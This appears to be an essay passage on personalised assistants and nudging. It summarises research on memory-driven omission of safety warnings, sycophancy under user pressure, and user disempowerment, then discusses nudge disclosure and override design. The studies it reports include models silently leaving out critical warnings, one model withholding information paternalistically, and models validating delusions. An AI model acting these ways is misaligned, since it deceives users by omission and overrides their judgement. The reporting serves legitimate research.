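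A new user presents the opposite problem, because the assistant has to act before it knows anything about her. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant trained on a thousand simulated people and then adapted to each real user from her feedback. In a study with 34 participants, satisfaction and trust rose as the assistant adapted. Until it adapts, it treats a user according to what it learned from the simulated people. One of the paper's examples of a preference worth learning is "Keep responses brief, skip explanations", which seems harmless.

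### A true preference applied too widely

Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested what happens when an assistant remembers a preference like that one. He gave five AI models questions about 100 everyday decisions concerning health, money, law and safety. Each question came with a few saved facts about the user, and for some of the answers the model's memory also included the line "Prefers short, simple answers." Two other models checked whether each answer contained the critical items, meaning information that would change the decision or protect the user.

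| Model | Missed a critical item, no stored preference | Missed one, short answers preferred | Made a value-dependent choice for the user, short answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 33% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 15% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 3% |

The last column covers 20 decisions that depend on the user's priorities, such as whether to take the train or fly with young children. Without the stored preference, the models chose for the user without mentioning the trade-off at most 3% of the time. When the preference was stored, Gemini answered the travel question with "Take the train" and two brief reasons.

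Between 78% and 96% of the answers that left out something critical gave no sign of it. Even a careful reader who can catch a false statement has no way to notice a missing warning unless she already knows about the danger.

The profile is correct that the people in these scenarios prefer short answers, but an assistant that treats this preference as permission to leave out dangers misreads it. Someone who asks for brevity is usually tired of long introductions and repeated disclaimers. She wasn't thinking about carbon monoxide, and would be horrified to learn that the assistant had omitted a warning about it because of her remark.

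A short answer can still include the critical information. In one scenario, a user with an attached garage has lost power in a storm and asks where to put a petrol generator so that it stays out of the rain. With only the basic facts in memory, Gemini wrote 333 words, beginning with a warning never to run it indoors or in the garage. With his preference for short answers in memory, it wrote 23 words and still told him to keep the generator at least 20 feet from the house, garage, windows and doors. Across all the models' answers, though, length explained most of the increase in omissions. Answers based on a stored preference or trait missed a critical item 14 percentage points more often than the others, but only 3 points more often than others of the same length.

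An assistant can also infer a user's preference from a passing comment. In another test, users mentioned in an unrelated chat, such as one about tidying a garage, that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms. The five models recorded this as a general trait in 78% to 100% of cases. Four of them then left out critical information more often on other subjects, but part of the increase came from simply having had an earlier chat. Compared with the same chat without the remark, only DeepSeek clearly left out critical information more often. When a similar trait was in its memory, DeepSeek's written reasoning usually included an unrequested decision to withhold something for the user's sake, which is paternalism in the ordinary sense.

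A third source of false preferences is the text an assistant reads on a user's behalf. Cahyono found that some models stored a preference that came from a web page as if the user had expressed it. Claude Haiku never did so, which suggests designers can prevent it.

He tried two remedies on a harder version of the test, in which the profile described an anxious user who liked short answers and the question itself asked the model to keep it simple. The first was an instruction never to leave out important information and to admit when details were missing. It made the models much more honest but not much more informative. Gemini still missed a critical item in 58% of its answers, down from 68%. The second remedy worked better. Before the model saw the profile, it listed what anyone in that situation must know, and then it wrote a short answer containing those points. Gemini's rate fell to 44%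 and DeepSeek's fell from 47% to 19%. Designers of other systems could also decide what a person needs to be told before considering what that person is like.

These percentages are rough. One AI model wrote the scenarios and another checked them. The only human reviewer was Cahyono, who isn't an expert in the 25 subjects they cover. All five models were inexpensive. Cahyono found no evidence that the omissions led to worse decisions on the whole. When GPT-6 Luna played the user and made a plan from each answer, 20% to 23% of the plans were harmful or uninformed, almost regardless of what was in memory. But Luna already had information about carbon monoxide that the people who most need a warning may lack.

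### Holding to a goal under pressure

A stored profile might also make an assistant too eager to agree. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine AI models short descriptions of imaginary users, with details such as age, work and personality. They compared the replies with those the models gave to the same messages without a description.

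The effect depended on the type of conversation. When users asked for personal advice, a judging model rated the personalised reply as more emotionally supportive in 66% of comparisons and more tentative in 70%, where 50% would mean no difference. Yet it rated that reply as more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 27%. Knowing something about the user apparently helped the models to suggest that she might be asking the wrong question. In debates, the personalised reply was more open to the user's opinion in 70% of comparisons. With one model, a sentence or two about the user's age, sex, education and work was enough to produce this effect, but a passage about the history of Washington, DC, was not.

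Kelley and Riedl propose that a profile strengthens whatever role the assistant is playing, so an adviser becomes more probing and a debating partner more accommodating. This explanation fits most of the results, but in a third set of conversations, where users asked whether they had behaved badly, personalisation did not consistently change how much blame the models assigned. The conversations also differed in ways other than the assistant's role.

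Their other test is closest to the phone owner's situation. They wrote 250 scenarios in which a person's long-term goal conflicts with an immediate preference, such as wanting to get fit without injury but also wanting extreme workouts now. One copy of Qwen3 235B gave advice, and another played the user, who pushed back for ten rounds, asking for shortcuts and playing down the difficulties. The assistant increasingly gave way to the immediate preference. A profile alone made no significant difference, but the assistant gave way significantly more often when the user's arguments drew on personal experiences, feelings and relationships.

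So an assistant that a woman has asked to keep her off videos after ten may refuse when she says "just this once" but allow them when she describes her terrible day. Some personal stories should change its response, though. If she says that her brother has just called in tears and can only talk through the blocked app, she has given a reason she didn't foresee when she made the request. The simulated users had no such reasons, because their instructions fixed the long-term goal and told them to resist whatever it required, so every concession counted as a failure. A real assistant has to tell a change of circumstances from a moment of weakness, which is hard because the person best placed to say which it is may also be the one who wants the videos.

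### What users like at the time

Kelley and Riedl's users were imaginary. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for "situational disempowerment" in about 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values.

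They illustrate the definition with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might persuade him that the forest is worthless scrub, or pressure him to put the economy above nature when those aren't his priorities. Or he might keep his own view but submit a public comment, drafted by the assistant, that doesn't express it. Deferring to an assistant isn't disempowering in itself, and neither is losing a skill, since few people are worse off for navigating by satellite instead of by the stars.

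A person's values seldom show in a single chat, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. An AI model rated each conversation from "none" to "severe". In a check, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. Anthropic reports severe potential in one conversation in 1,300 for distorted beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. Mild potential was more common, occurring in one in 50 to one in 70 conversations for each kind. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

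Severe cases are rare, but a service with a hundred million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 in which the assistant might seriously distort someone's beliefs. Claude confirmed some users' beliefs that they were being followed or had a divine mission. It called people's partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side. It also wrote complete romantic messages, which users appear to have sent unchanged, and gave instructions such as waiting three or four hours before replying.

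Users had usually asked Claude to tell them whether they were in the wrong or what to say next, and they seldom argued with the answer. In Anthropic's view, people were voluntarily handing over their judgement, and Claude was going along with it.

To find out how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues turned to a separate set of more than 500,000, which users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They compared the share of thumbs up with the share among all rated conversations:

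| What the assistant affected | Where it might have disempowered the user | Where the user seems to have adopted or acted on its output |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above the overall share | Above the overall share |
| Value judgements | Above | Below |
| Actions | Above | Below |

Some users who had sent Claude's messages to partners or relatives came back and said "it wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their intuition. Their low ratings are not surprising, because the researchers identified these cases partly by expressions of regret. The figures also don't show that the same people changed their minds, because each user rated a whole conversation and nobody followed users from one chat to the next. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't.

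The result for beliefs is the most troubling. Users who had adopted a conspiracy theory, and in some cases ended relationships or confronted people because of it, were still pleased with the conversation. Like Bob, the imaginary convert to conspiracy theories, they would count as better off by their own judgement.

The ratings matter because companies use people's preferences to train assistants. They typically train a "preference model" to predict which reply people would like best, then reward the assistant for replies that score well. Most of the data record what people liked at the time. If users tend to approve when an assistant takes over their judgement, training on approval will teach it to do so more often, though nobody at the company intends this.

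Sharma and colleagues checked whether one such preference model had this effect. They created 360 conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. They then used the preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, to select the top-scoring reply from larger and larger batches. If the model favoured disempowering replies, they should have been selected more often as the batches grew, but their share hardly changed. This is a better result than users' thumbs ratings would suggest, but it also means that the training signal did little to discourage disempowering replies.

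The test's standard is open to dispute. It counted a direct answer to a question about values as disempowering, and a reply that sent users back to their own values as better. A woman who asks whether she was rude to her sister, and is asked in return what she values in a sister, may feel that the assistant has decided what help she ought to want. Sharma and colleagues allow that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer, and a person can hold that wish on reflection. The grading was also inconsistent, since identical advice sometimes passed only because the assistant had added something like "but you know best".

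A company could ask for ratings later, when users know how things turned out. A week after drafting a user's message to her ex-partner, an assistant might ask whether she sent it and whether she is glad. Later ratings would reveal many regretted actions but not false beliefs, which the company would have to check against the facts. Distorted value judgements are even harder to detect, because there may be no fact to check and the user may never notice that her judgement has changed.

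Sharma and colleagues suggest training assistants on long-term outcomes, having them check in with users from time to time, and letting them remember what their users value. Cahyono's results show why an assistant that remembers also needs to check in. The assistant could ask the man with the generator whether he meant his preference for short answers to apply to safety warnings.

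## Telling users that they are being steered, and why

Users can correct a machine's mistakes about them only if they know what it has assumed. Companies that steer people often promise to be "transparent", but the word covers several kinds of disclosure, some of which would not help users correct those mistakes.

### Four things to disclose

A company could tell a phone's owner four things about the delay on her social media app:

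| What the company discloses | Example |
|---|---|
| That it steers her | "This phone sometimes delays apps." |
| By what technique | "A short wait makes people less likely to open an app out of habit." |
| Towards what goal | "We added the wait to help you get to sleep by eleven." |
| On what belief about her | "You watched two hours of videos last night, so we think you are having trouble stopping." |

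A user who knows that her phone delays apps won't blame a slow connection, and she can look for the setting. If she also knows how the delay works, she can watch for its effect on her. But she still doesn't know what the company has assumed about her, so she can't tell the company if it is wrong, and if she switches the delay off, the company won't learn why.

The man who scrolls after a late shift can respond to the message about the goal by saying he doesn't want to be asleep by eleven. The message about the company's belief helps when the goal is right but the reasoning is wrong. For example, a woman who does want more sleep might read it and point out that her son was watching cartoons on her phone.

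Experiments on disclosure often don't separate these things. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, cites a review that found researchers had disclosed nine aspects of nudges. Michaelsen proposes that, to protect people from manipulation, they should at least be told that a nudge is present and what it aims at, and points out that some experiments told people less. Michaelsen's examples of what people might learn don't include a designer's belief about the individual user, probably because most of the experiments gave everyone in a group the same default.

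### What a designer could defend in public

In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein adopt a "publicity principle" from the philosopher John Rawls, which rules out any policy that a government would be unable or unwilling to defend openly to its citizens. Thaler and Sunstein think companies should follow it too. A company that secretly made videos stutter to make people lose interest would probably violate this principle.

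The principle catches designers who would be embarrassed by what they do, but not those who are sincerely mistaken. A team whose members all go to bed at ten would happily go on television to defend a strict bedtime. The student in Cologne who wanted to protect a stranger "from himself" wasn't hiding anything either. Carnegie Mellon University quotes the researcher David Hagmann as saying that policymakers want to influence people in ways "they can defend on TV". He thinks nudging with defaults raises no ethical concerns, but only if the default is best for the individual. To meet that condition, designers still have to know what the individual wants.

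A company could also keep quiet about a delay that it would be willing to defend. The philosopher Luc Bovens therefore distinguished between disclosing that one uses a certain kind of nudge and making each instance recognisable to the person it affects. If the company states in the phone's terms of use that it may delay apps "to support wellbeing", it discloses the kind of nudge, but when an app is delayed at 10:40 p.m., the owner may still think that her connection is slow. Bovens wanted people to be able to "unmask the manipulation if they wish to do so", so an attentive person must be able to spot each nudge, though it needn't be labelled.

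An attentive owner would soon notice a delay that always starts at ten. But she could watch a feed closely for a year without discovering that it ranks videos lower after ten, because she never sees the order it would otherwise have used. The company has to tell her about this kind of steering each time it happens, or at least let her ask.

### Whether nudges survive disclosure

Bovens suspected that nudges "typically work best in the dark". In 2011, a House of Lords committee thought that telling people directly about a nudge would be ethically better, but it accepted nudges that a perceptive person could detect, partly because fuller disclosure might make them less effective.

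Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, tested this with advance directives, the forms on which people state what medical treatment they would want if they were dying and too ill to say. They recruited Carnegie Mellon alumni and *New York Times* readers, whose average age was about 50, to fill in an imaginary one online. The form came with answers already ticked, at random, either for treatment that prolongs life or for putting comfort first. Some people learned about the ticked answers beforehand and others only afterwards. Everyone then completed the form again with nothing ticked. The table gives the share who chose comfort, averaged over five treatments such as dialysis and feeding tubes:

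| | Comfort ticked in advance | Prolonging life ticked in advance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not warned | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| Warned beforehand | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| The unwarned group's second form, after they learned of the default | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

The default still worked on people who knew about it. Loewenstein and colleagues write that policymakers can be open about a nudge with "little diminution" in its effect, but this understates the loss, since the effect was more than two fifths smaller among people who had been warned. However, the warning also said that other people had received the opposite default, so nobody had reason to take the ticked answers as advice. A default chosen by a doctor might have kept more of its effect.

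The default had no effect on answers to a more general question. More than three quarters of people said their overall aim was comfort, whichever answer was ticked in advance and whether or not they had been warned. They seem to have had firm views about how they wanted to die and weaker ones about dialysis.

In *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016) found that telling people about a default did not weaken its effect. In one experiment, they offered about 200 people at a university free hot chocolate. On some occasions it came with whipped cream unless people declined it, and on others it came without cream unless they asked for it. Without an explanation, 100% had cream when it was the default and 6% when it wasn't. When a sign explained the default and its purpose, the figures were 90% and 2%.

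In another experiment, 779 people imagined renting a flat with up to 14 optional upgrades. They took 8.8 on average when the rent already included them, and 4.5 when they had to add them. Explaining what the landlord was trying to do left this difference unchanged, but people did use what they learned about the landlord's aims. Under either default, they took fewer luxury upgrades after the explanation, 4.9 instead of 6.1, but just as many environmentally friendly ones.

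Steffel and colleagues think this is because people given a default start by looking for reasons to keep it, even when they know about it. Asking people to explain why they would prefer one option or the other reduced the default's influence. A phone company that wanted its users to make up their own minds would do better to ask for their reasons during set-up than to warn them about defaults.

Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018), in *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?*, tested two kinds of disclosure, separately and together. They gave 498 students €10 each and asked how much they would contribute to reducing carbon emissions. Most saw a suggested contribution of €8. Some of these students also read that the suggestion might influence them, some read that its purpose was to raise contributions, and some read both. The suggestion raised contributions in every version,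 and neither statement made a significant difference, although the researchers had expected the first to annoy people and the second to win them over.

*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025), the newest meta-analysis, combines 23 publications. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than undisclosed ones, by 0.12 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.01 to 0.23. This advantage disappeared under two of the three corrections for journals' tendency to publish striking results, and in the studies that also had a group with no nudge. An earlier version of the analysis, *‘Fear of the Light’?*, had found no difference. These results seem enough to conclude that disclosure rarely makes a default much less effective in experiments, but not that it makes one more effective.

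It is less certain how far this applies to a phone. Defaults account for 103 of the 117 comparisons in the meta-analysis, and only two studies took place outside a laboratory or an online survey. The stakes were mostly a few coins or a few minutes. In many experiments the researchers benefited if people went along with the nudge, and some disclosures were close to requests to do so. Michaelsen calls a nudge with such a disclosure a "double nudge". The phone message "This wait will help you keep your promise to yourself" discloses the purpose of the wait, but it also adds some guilt.

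People may also not take in the disclosure. In several studies that checked, only about half of the participants, or fewer, could answer a simple multiple-choice question about it. Others had noticed the nudge without being told. If the "informed" and "uninformed" groups knew much the same, it isn't surprising that they behaved alike.

Averages can hide opposite reactions to disclosure. Lau's *When Nudges Speak Up* describes a 2025 experiment by Tobias Schütze and colleagues, in which 623 people decided how much of €10 to give to charity, on a form that suggested giving all of it. Disclosing the purpose of the suggestion didn't weaken its effect on average, and people who took a long time to decide gave more when they knew the purpose. But among these slow deciders, those who particularly dislike being influenced were more likely to give nothing, especially when the disclosure was in bold.

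A company might be tempted to disclose whatever makes its nudges work best. A review described on a University of Pennsylvania website covered 87 tests and found that disclosure had beneficial effects in 38% of them and no effect in 60%. Explaining how a nudge works was the only element of disclosure that seemed to increase the nudge's effect. A company following this evidence would tell users about its technique, but might never mention its goal or the belief behind it, which users could have corrected.

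### Knowing about a nudge and agreeing to it

If people keep a default after being told about it, the default is still effective, but that doesn't show that they have consented to it. Suppose 80% of phone owners read a full explanation of the delay and leave it on. Some want it, some don't care, and others meant to switch it off but haven't got round to it, as often happens with defaults.

In *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare*, Gerver, Banerjee and John (2024) explained to 1,518 British citizens what a nudge is and asked whether they agreed to be nudged. They then nudged everyone, including the 29% who had refused, with a form that suggested giving £2 of any extra winnings to charity. Of those who had agreed, 68% kept to the suggested sum, as did 66% of those who had refused.

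The researchers then told everyone what they had done and let them change their donations. Only 7% of the refusers wanted to, compared with 6% of the others. But the refusers resented the nudge 1.3 points more on a scale of 0 to 10, and were about 1.6 points less happy. A company that had looked only at the donations would have concluded that the two groups were equally content.

Some of the difference in mood may have had other causes, because generally less trusting people were more likely to refuse. The researchers adjusted for trust and other traits but could not randomly assign people to consent. Asking for permission and then ignoring the answer may also upset people more than never asking. Still, two thirds of those who explicitly refused behaved as the designer wanted, so a user's silence after a disclosure is poor evidence that she agrees.

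The phone company can get better evidence of what a user wants by adding a question to its explanation: "We delay this app after ten to help you sleep. Do you want us to?" If the delay stays off until she answers, it can't remain on just because she did nothing. She might still say yes because it sounds respectable, but the company will at least have her explicit answer.

### Hao and Farah

People also draw conclusions about themselves from the way a machine treats them. Brown thinks that clicks are poor evidence of what users want, but that a feed based on them can still help users find out who they are. He imagines Hao, a bisexual man in his mid-forties who has been with his wife since his early twenties. His wife and some of his friends know he is bisexual, but it plays little part in his daily life. Then he notices that many posts in his feed are aimed at LGBTQ+ people. He infers that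 he behaves online like other LGBTQ+ people, and begins to want to explore this side of himself.

Something similar happened to the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist.

Farah, another of Brown's imaginary users, grew up in a conservative Muslim family and now considers herself a progressive Muslim. Her feed is full of posts for conservative Muslim women. It annoys her to think that she still behaves like one, so she spends more time with progressive friends and sees less of her relatives. But if she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents, the software may be choosing posts based on her address rather than her behaviour. She would then have distanced herself from her family to overcome a trait she didn't have.

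Hao could be making the same mistake if he lives in the Castro, San Francisco's gay neighbourhood. It would matter less to him than to Farah, because he already knew he was bisexual and the feed only made him think about it, while she took the feed as evidence of something she had not known.

The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people who learn about their own minds from an algorithm give up the job of making up their minds themselves, because its verdicts are based on what other people in some group have done. Brown replies that Hao and House treat the feed as a question to answer for themselves, not as a verdict to accept. He adds that it can be reasonable to learn from similar people, for instance when deciding whether to have a child. This is a good defence of Hao and House, but Farah also reflected on her feed, and it didn't help her because she was wrong about why she was seeing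 the posts.

Brown therefore wants feeds to explain their recommendations in specific terms. "People like you enjoyed this" would be useless to Farah. She needs to know whether "like you" means people who watch the same videos or people who live nearby, and how much each counts. Some systems choose a recommendation first and then produce an explanation that reveals little about how they chose it. If that explanation is plausible but wrong, Farah is no better off and may be more confident in her mistake.

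The phone's delay can mislead its owner in the same way. The man who scrolls after his shift may wonder whether his phone has detected a problem he hadn't noticed. If the company says every phone comes with the delay, he can stop wondering. If the company has singled him out, it should tell him why, but tentatively. The man in Zhao and colleagues' study who cooked with his friends knew exactly what the system had concluded about him, and the conclusion still made him doubt himself for a while.

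Brown also worries that giving users more control could leave them with fewer chances to discover something about themselves. If House had always told Spotify exactly what to play, she would probably never have asked for sapphic music, and the playlist that set her thinking would not have appeared. Brown suggests controls that show users how the system has grouped them. Hao's feed could show that he often looks at posts popular with LGBTQ+ people, and give him the option to see more.

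This would preserve the chance of discovery, but it has risks Brown doesn't discuss. Hao's wife already knows, but another user's partner might be looking over his shoulder when the question appears. A nineteen-year-old might also give the system's guess about her sexuality more weight than the data justify. For sensitive subjects, it would be better to put the system's guesses on a page that users can open when they choose.

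### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, requires all but the smallest companies to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language. They must name the criteria that matter most in deciding what users see, explain why some count for more than others, and describe any options for changing the parameters. If users can choose between several ways of ranking, the choice has to be easy to reach from the feed itself. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling.

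In Bovens's terms, the rules on parameters mostly require companies to disclose what kinds of steering they use. A platform could explain in its terms and conditions that location and viewing history both affect the feed, and Farah could read them without learning which one had filled her feed with conservative posts. The Act is stricter about advertisements. Users must be able to find out, from each advertisement, the main reasons they are seeing it. A similar rule for recommended posts would help Farah more than longer terms and conditions. None of these rules would help with the phone's delay, which doesn't recommend anything.

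A feed without profiling would have prevented Farah's mistake, though it would also have given Hao nothing to think about. Facebook and Instagram offered such feeds, but the option was hard to find, and the apps went back to the profiled feed when users closed and reopened them. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court provisionally ordered Meta to make the choice easy for Dutch users and to remember it, after a complaint by Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group. While an app keeps switching people back, its usage figures are poor evidence of which feed they want, because someone who chose the unprofiled feed on Monday may be recorded as using the profiled one on Tuesday.

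## How easy it should be to override the machine

Someone who learns that her phone is steering her may want to override it, for one evening or for good. If the designer has misjudged what she wants, she should be able to do so immediately. But if the designer has judged her correctly, her wish to skip the delay at 10:40 p.m. comes from the urge she wanted help with, and a delay she can dismiss with one tap may do little for her. The designer has to decide how hard overriding will be without knowing which case applies.

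### A short delay or a day's lock

The right answer depends on how likely the designer is to be right about a user, and on how much damage the machine does when the designer is wrong:

net value = p × b × s − (1 − p) × h

Here p is the chance that the user really does want the machine to hold her back, b is the benefit to her of an impulse she resists, s is the share of impulses the machine gets her to resist, and h is the harm it does to someone the designer has misjudged. Suppose that b is 5. A ten-second delay stops people 40% of the time (s = 0.4) and barely troubles those who didn't want it (h = 0.2). A lock until the next day stops people 95% of the time, but it can cut off someone who badly needs the app (h = 20). The numbers are invented, but they give a clear pattern:

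| Chance that the designer is right | Ten-second delay | Day's lock |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| 70% | 1.3 | −2.7 |

The lock is better than the delay only if the designer is right at least 88% of the time, and below about 81% it does more harm than good. The delay does some good even if the designer is right about only one user in ten. An easy override therefore protects users when the designer misjudges what they want, but on some nights a ten-second delay won't be enough to stop a user who wanted to be stopped.

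The formula oversimplifies the problem. The woman who wishes she scrolled less may have a friend in crisis one evening, so p has to vary with the evening as well as the person. Even a user who asked for the lock will sometimes have a good reason to get past it. The formula also uses a single figure for s, although the people who most want help may be the quickest to tap through a delay.

### The car that would not start

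Few Americans wore seat belts in 1973. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had first accepted a warning light and buzzer, but drivers silenced the buzzer by tying a knot in the belt or by fastening it and tucking it behind the seat. From August 1973 the agency required new cars to have an interlock, which kept the engine from starting until the people in front had pulled out or fastened their belts after sitting down.

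Westefeld and Phillips (1975) sent observers to watch traffic in 19 cities for *Safety Belt Interlock System*, a survey for the US government. In February 1974, 64% of drivers and front-seat passengers in cars with the interlock were wearing both lap and shoulder belts, but by November the figure had fallen to 41%. In the previous year's cars, which had only the light and buzzer, it stayed between 3% and 6%.

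In telephone interviews, 33% of drivers of the new cars said that somebody had disabled the interlock, usually by unplugging the sensor in the seat. Another 13% had left it working but bypassed it on some journeys, for example by hooking the belt to the door handle. They complained that the belt was uncomfortable or inconvenient, or said they didn't need it on short trips. About one driver in five reported a fault in the interlock, most often that the car would not start even with the belt fastened, and half of these drivers still hadn't had it fixed. Overall, 59% had an unfavourable impression of the system, including 41% of those who usually wore both belts.

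The seat-belt interlock had no convenient button for skipping it once. A driver who resented buckling up to move his car out of the garage could unplug the sensor, but that disabled the interlock for every later journey, including long ones on which he might have accepted it. An easy built-in way to skip the belt for a short trip might have kept more interlocks working, though some drivers would have used it every day.

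Regulators had some warning of this. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) describes a rental-car study, the only study the regulator is known to have funded beforehand. Drivers wore belts on 56% of trips with the interlock and about half of trips with only a reminder, so the interlock added little. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car.

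Congress ended the interlock requirement in October 1974. President Gerald Ford thought the goal laudable but called the system "intensely unpopular with the American motorist" (Ford Library, 1974). According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2013), Congress acted because of "consumer non-acceptance". It barred the agency from requiring interlocks or buzzers that sounded for more than eight seconds, and from accepting either as a way to meet its standard. The agency then required a light and chime lasting four to eight seconds. In a test on rental cars in Phoenix, 13.1% of drivers with the new reminder wore both belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers with no reminder, the Transportation Research Board reports.

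Judged by belt use alone, the interlock was a success. Even at the end of 1974, people in cars that had it were about eight times as likely to wear both belts as people in the previous year's cars, though the newer cars also had a better belt. But the regulator had imposed the interlock on millions of people who hadn't asked for it, and those people got it abolished. Drivers who liked it lost it too, and were left without any reminder long enough to be useful. A phone company that put a day's lock on every phone would run the same risk, which the formula leaves out.

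In 2012 Congress relaxed the ban. The U.S. Code had said a safety standard could not "require or allow" compliance by interlock. The present section, *Nonuse of safety belts*, only forbids a standard from requiring one. Researchers have also tested a milder interlock that acts on the gearshift instead of the starter. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* describes a test with 32 people in Maryland who had recently been fined for not wearing a belt and admitted they didn't always wear one. They were 21% more likely to buckle up with this interlock than with a persistent reminder. The test lasted only a week and the cars weren't their own, so it couldn't show whether they would eventually have unplugged the interlock.

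### Who overrides a speed limiter

*Overall Field Trial Results* (Lai, Chorlton and Carsten, 2007) reports on a British government project in which 79 people each drove a modified car for six months. The car had a map of speed limits and could keep the driver within them. The limiter was off for the first month, on for the next four and off again for the last month.

*Executive Summary of Project Results* (Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues, 2008) describes a speed limiter that drivers could override by pressing a red button on the steering wheel or pushing the accelerator to the floor. The limiter came back on when they slowed to below the limit, entered a new speed zone or pressed another button. The pedal override is a clever choice for emergencies, because a driver who suddenly needs to get out of danger will probably floor the accelerator anyway. Because the limiter comes back on automatically,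 drivers also don't have to remember to reset it after overtaking a lorry.

While the limiter was on, people sped much less on most kinds of road, and the fastest driving fell the most. Once it was off, most of the speeding returned. Drivers overrode it most on 70 mph roads, for about 16% of the distance they covered there. Overriding was more common among young drivers, men, and people who had said beforehand that they intended to speed. Lai and colleagues conclude that the drivers who most needed the limiter generally used it least. An earlier British study, *Would those who need ISA use it*, had found much the same. Its drivers used a voluntary limiter for about half their driving time, and those who admitted to enjoying speed used it less.

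In terms of road safety, these drivers needed the limiter most, but they may not have wanted it. A man who says in advance that he means to speed, and then overrides the limiter on a motorway, is carrying out his plan. If the limiter were there only for his sake, his overrides would suggest that its designer had misjudged him. But speeding endangers other people, which gives a government a reason to restrain him whatever he wants. The drivers who hadn't intended to speed are more like the phone's owner. On 30 mph roads they overrode the limiter about as much as those who had intended to speed, so some of them were probably giving in to an impulse, and a limiter that was harder to override might have suited them better.

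At the end of the trials, 54% of participants were willing to have a limiter in their own car if using it was voluntary, and 56% approved of making all drivers use one. Some of the 56% may have wanted the firmer restraint for themselves, while others may have wanted it for other drivers, as Sugden suspects of people who vote for nudges. All the participants had volunteered to drive the cars, so public support could well be lower.

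The European Union has made speed assistance easy to override. Since July 2024, its General Safety Regulation has required every new car to have a speed assistance system. Drivers must be able to exceed the speed it prompts and to switch it off, but it comes back on each time they start the car. This suits drivers who usually want the help, but those who never want it have to switch it off on every journey.

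The EU can defend this nuisance by pointing to the people killed by speeding. A company that steers users for their own good can't use that defence, and a court has already ordered Meta to stop its apps from undoing Dutch users' choice of feed. A phone therefore needs two controls. "Skip it tonight" should leave the delay in place for tomorrow, and "Stop doing this" should remove it until the owner turns it back on.

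### Turning up the heat

Anyone who feels cold can override a thermostat in a second. Brown, Johnstone and colleagues (2013), in *Testing the effect of defaults on the thermostat settings of OECD employees*, changed the default temperature in an office building in winter and recorded for six weeks what the staff chose. Each 1°C reduction in the default lowered the chosen setting by 0.38°C on average. According to their working paper, lowering the default by one degree reduced the chosen settings more than lowering it by two. People who had often adjusted their thermostats before the experiment were less affected.

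People may not bother to get up and turn the dial when a room is one degree cooler, but they may when it is two degrees cooler, and then they set the temperature themselves. If that is the explanation, a designer who offers an easy override can achieve less by attempting a larger change. For example, a phone delay that began at eight in the evening might irritate people into switching it off, when they would have tolerated one that began at ten.

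Unlike the office workers, whose employer paid for the energy, the people who overrode their thermostats in *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) were paying for their own. The study followed 1,385 Californian households that had volunteered for a free smart thermostat, which lets people schedule temperatures and change them from a phone. A randomly chosen group received one, and the rest kept what they had. Engineers had predicted savings of 1.3% on electricity and 4.0% on gas. Over 18 months, the smart thermostats cut electricity use by 0.09% and raised gas use by 1.70%, and neither change was statistically significant.

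People used the scheduling feature, and on average they scheduled thrifty temperatures. But they also overrode their schedules about 1.7 times a day, mostly to settings that used more energy. Someone who felt cold in bed could now turn on the heating without getting up. Brandon and colleagues conclude that users' behaviour explains why the predicted savings never appeared.

Their evidence for this explanation is weaker than their evidence that the savings were missing. Households that scheduled more settings than the median used about 8% less gas than the control group, but they may already have been more careful with energy. Those that overrode their thermostats less than the median did not save a significant amount. The researchers think this is because an override changes energy use only briefly. If so, it is hard to see how overrides alone could have eliminated the savings.

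It is also unclear how many overrides were lapses. Somebody who schedules 64°F on a mild afternoon and turns it up on a freezing night may have learned that 64°F is too cold. A few households set the heating to about 55°F every morning, which in effect turned it off, and then overrode this when they came home, at a different time each day. They were using the thermostat sensibly, although their overrides look wasteful in the data because they raised the setting by ten degrees or more. A designer who made overriding harder would have left these people in a cold house.

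### One constraint, several writers

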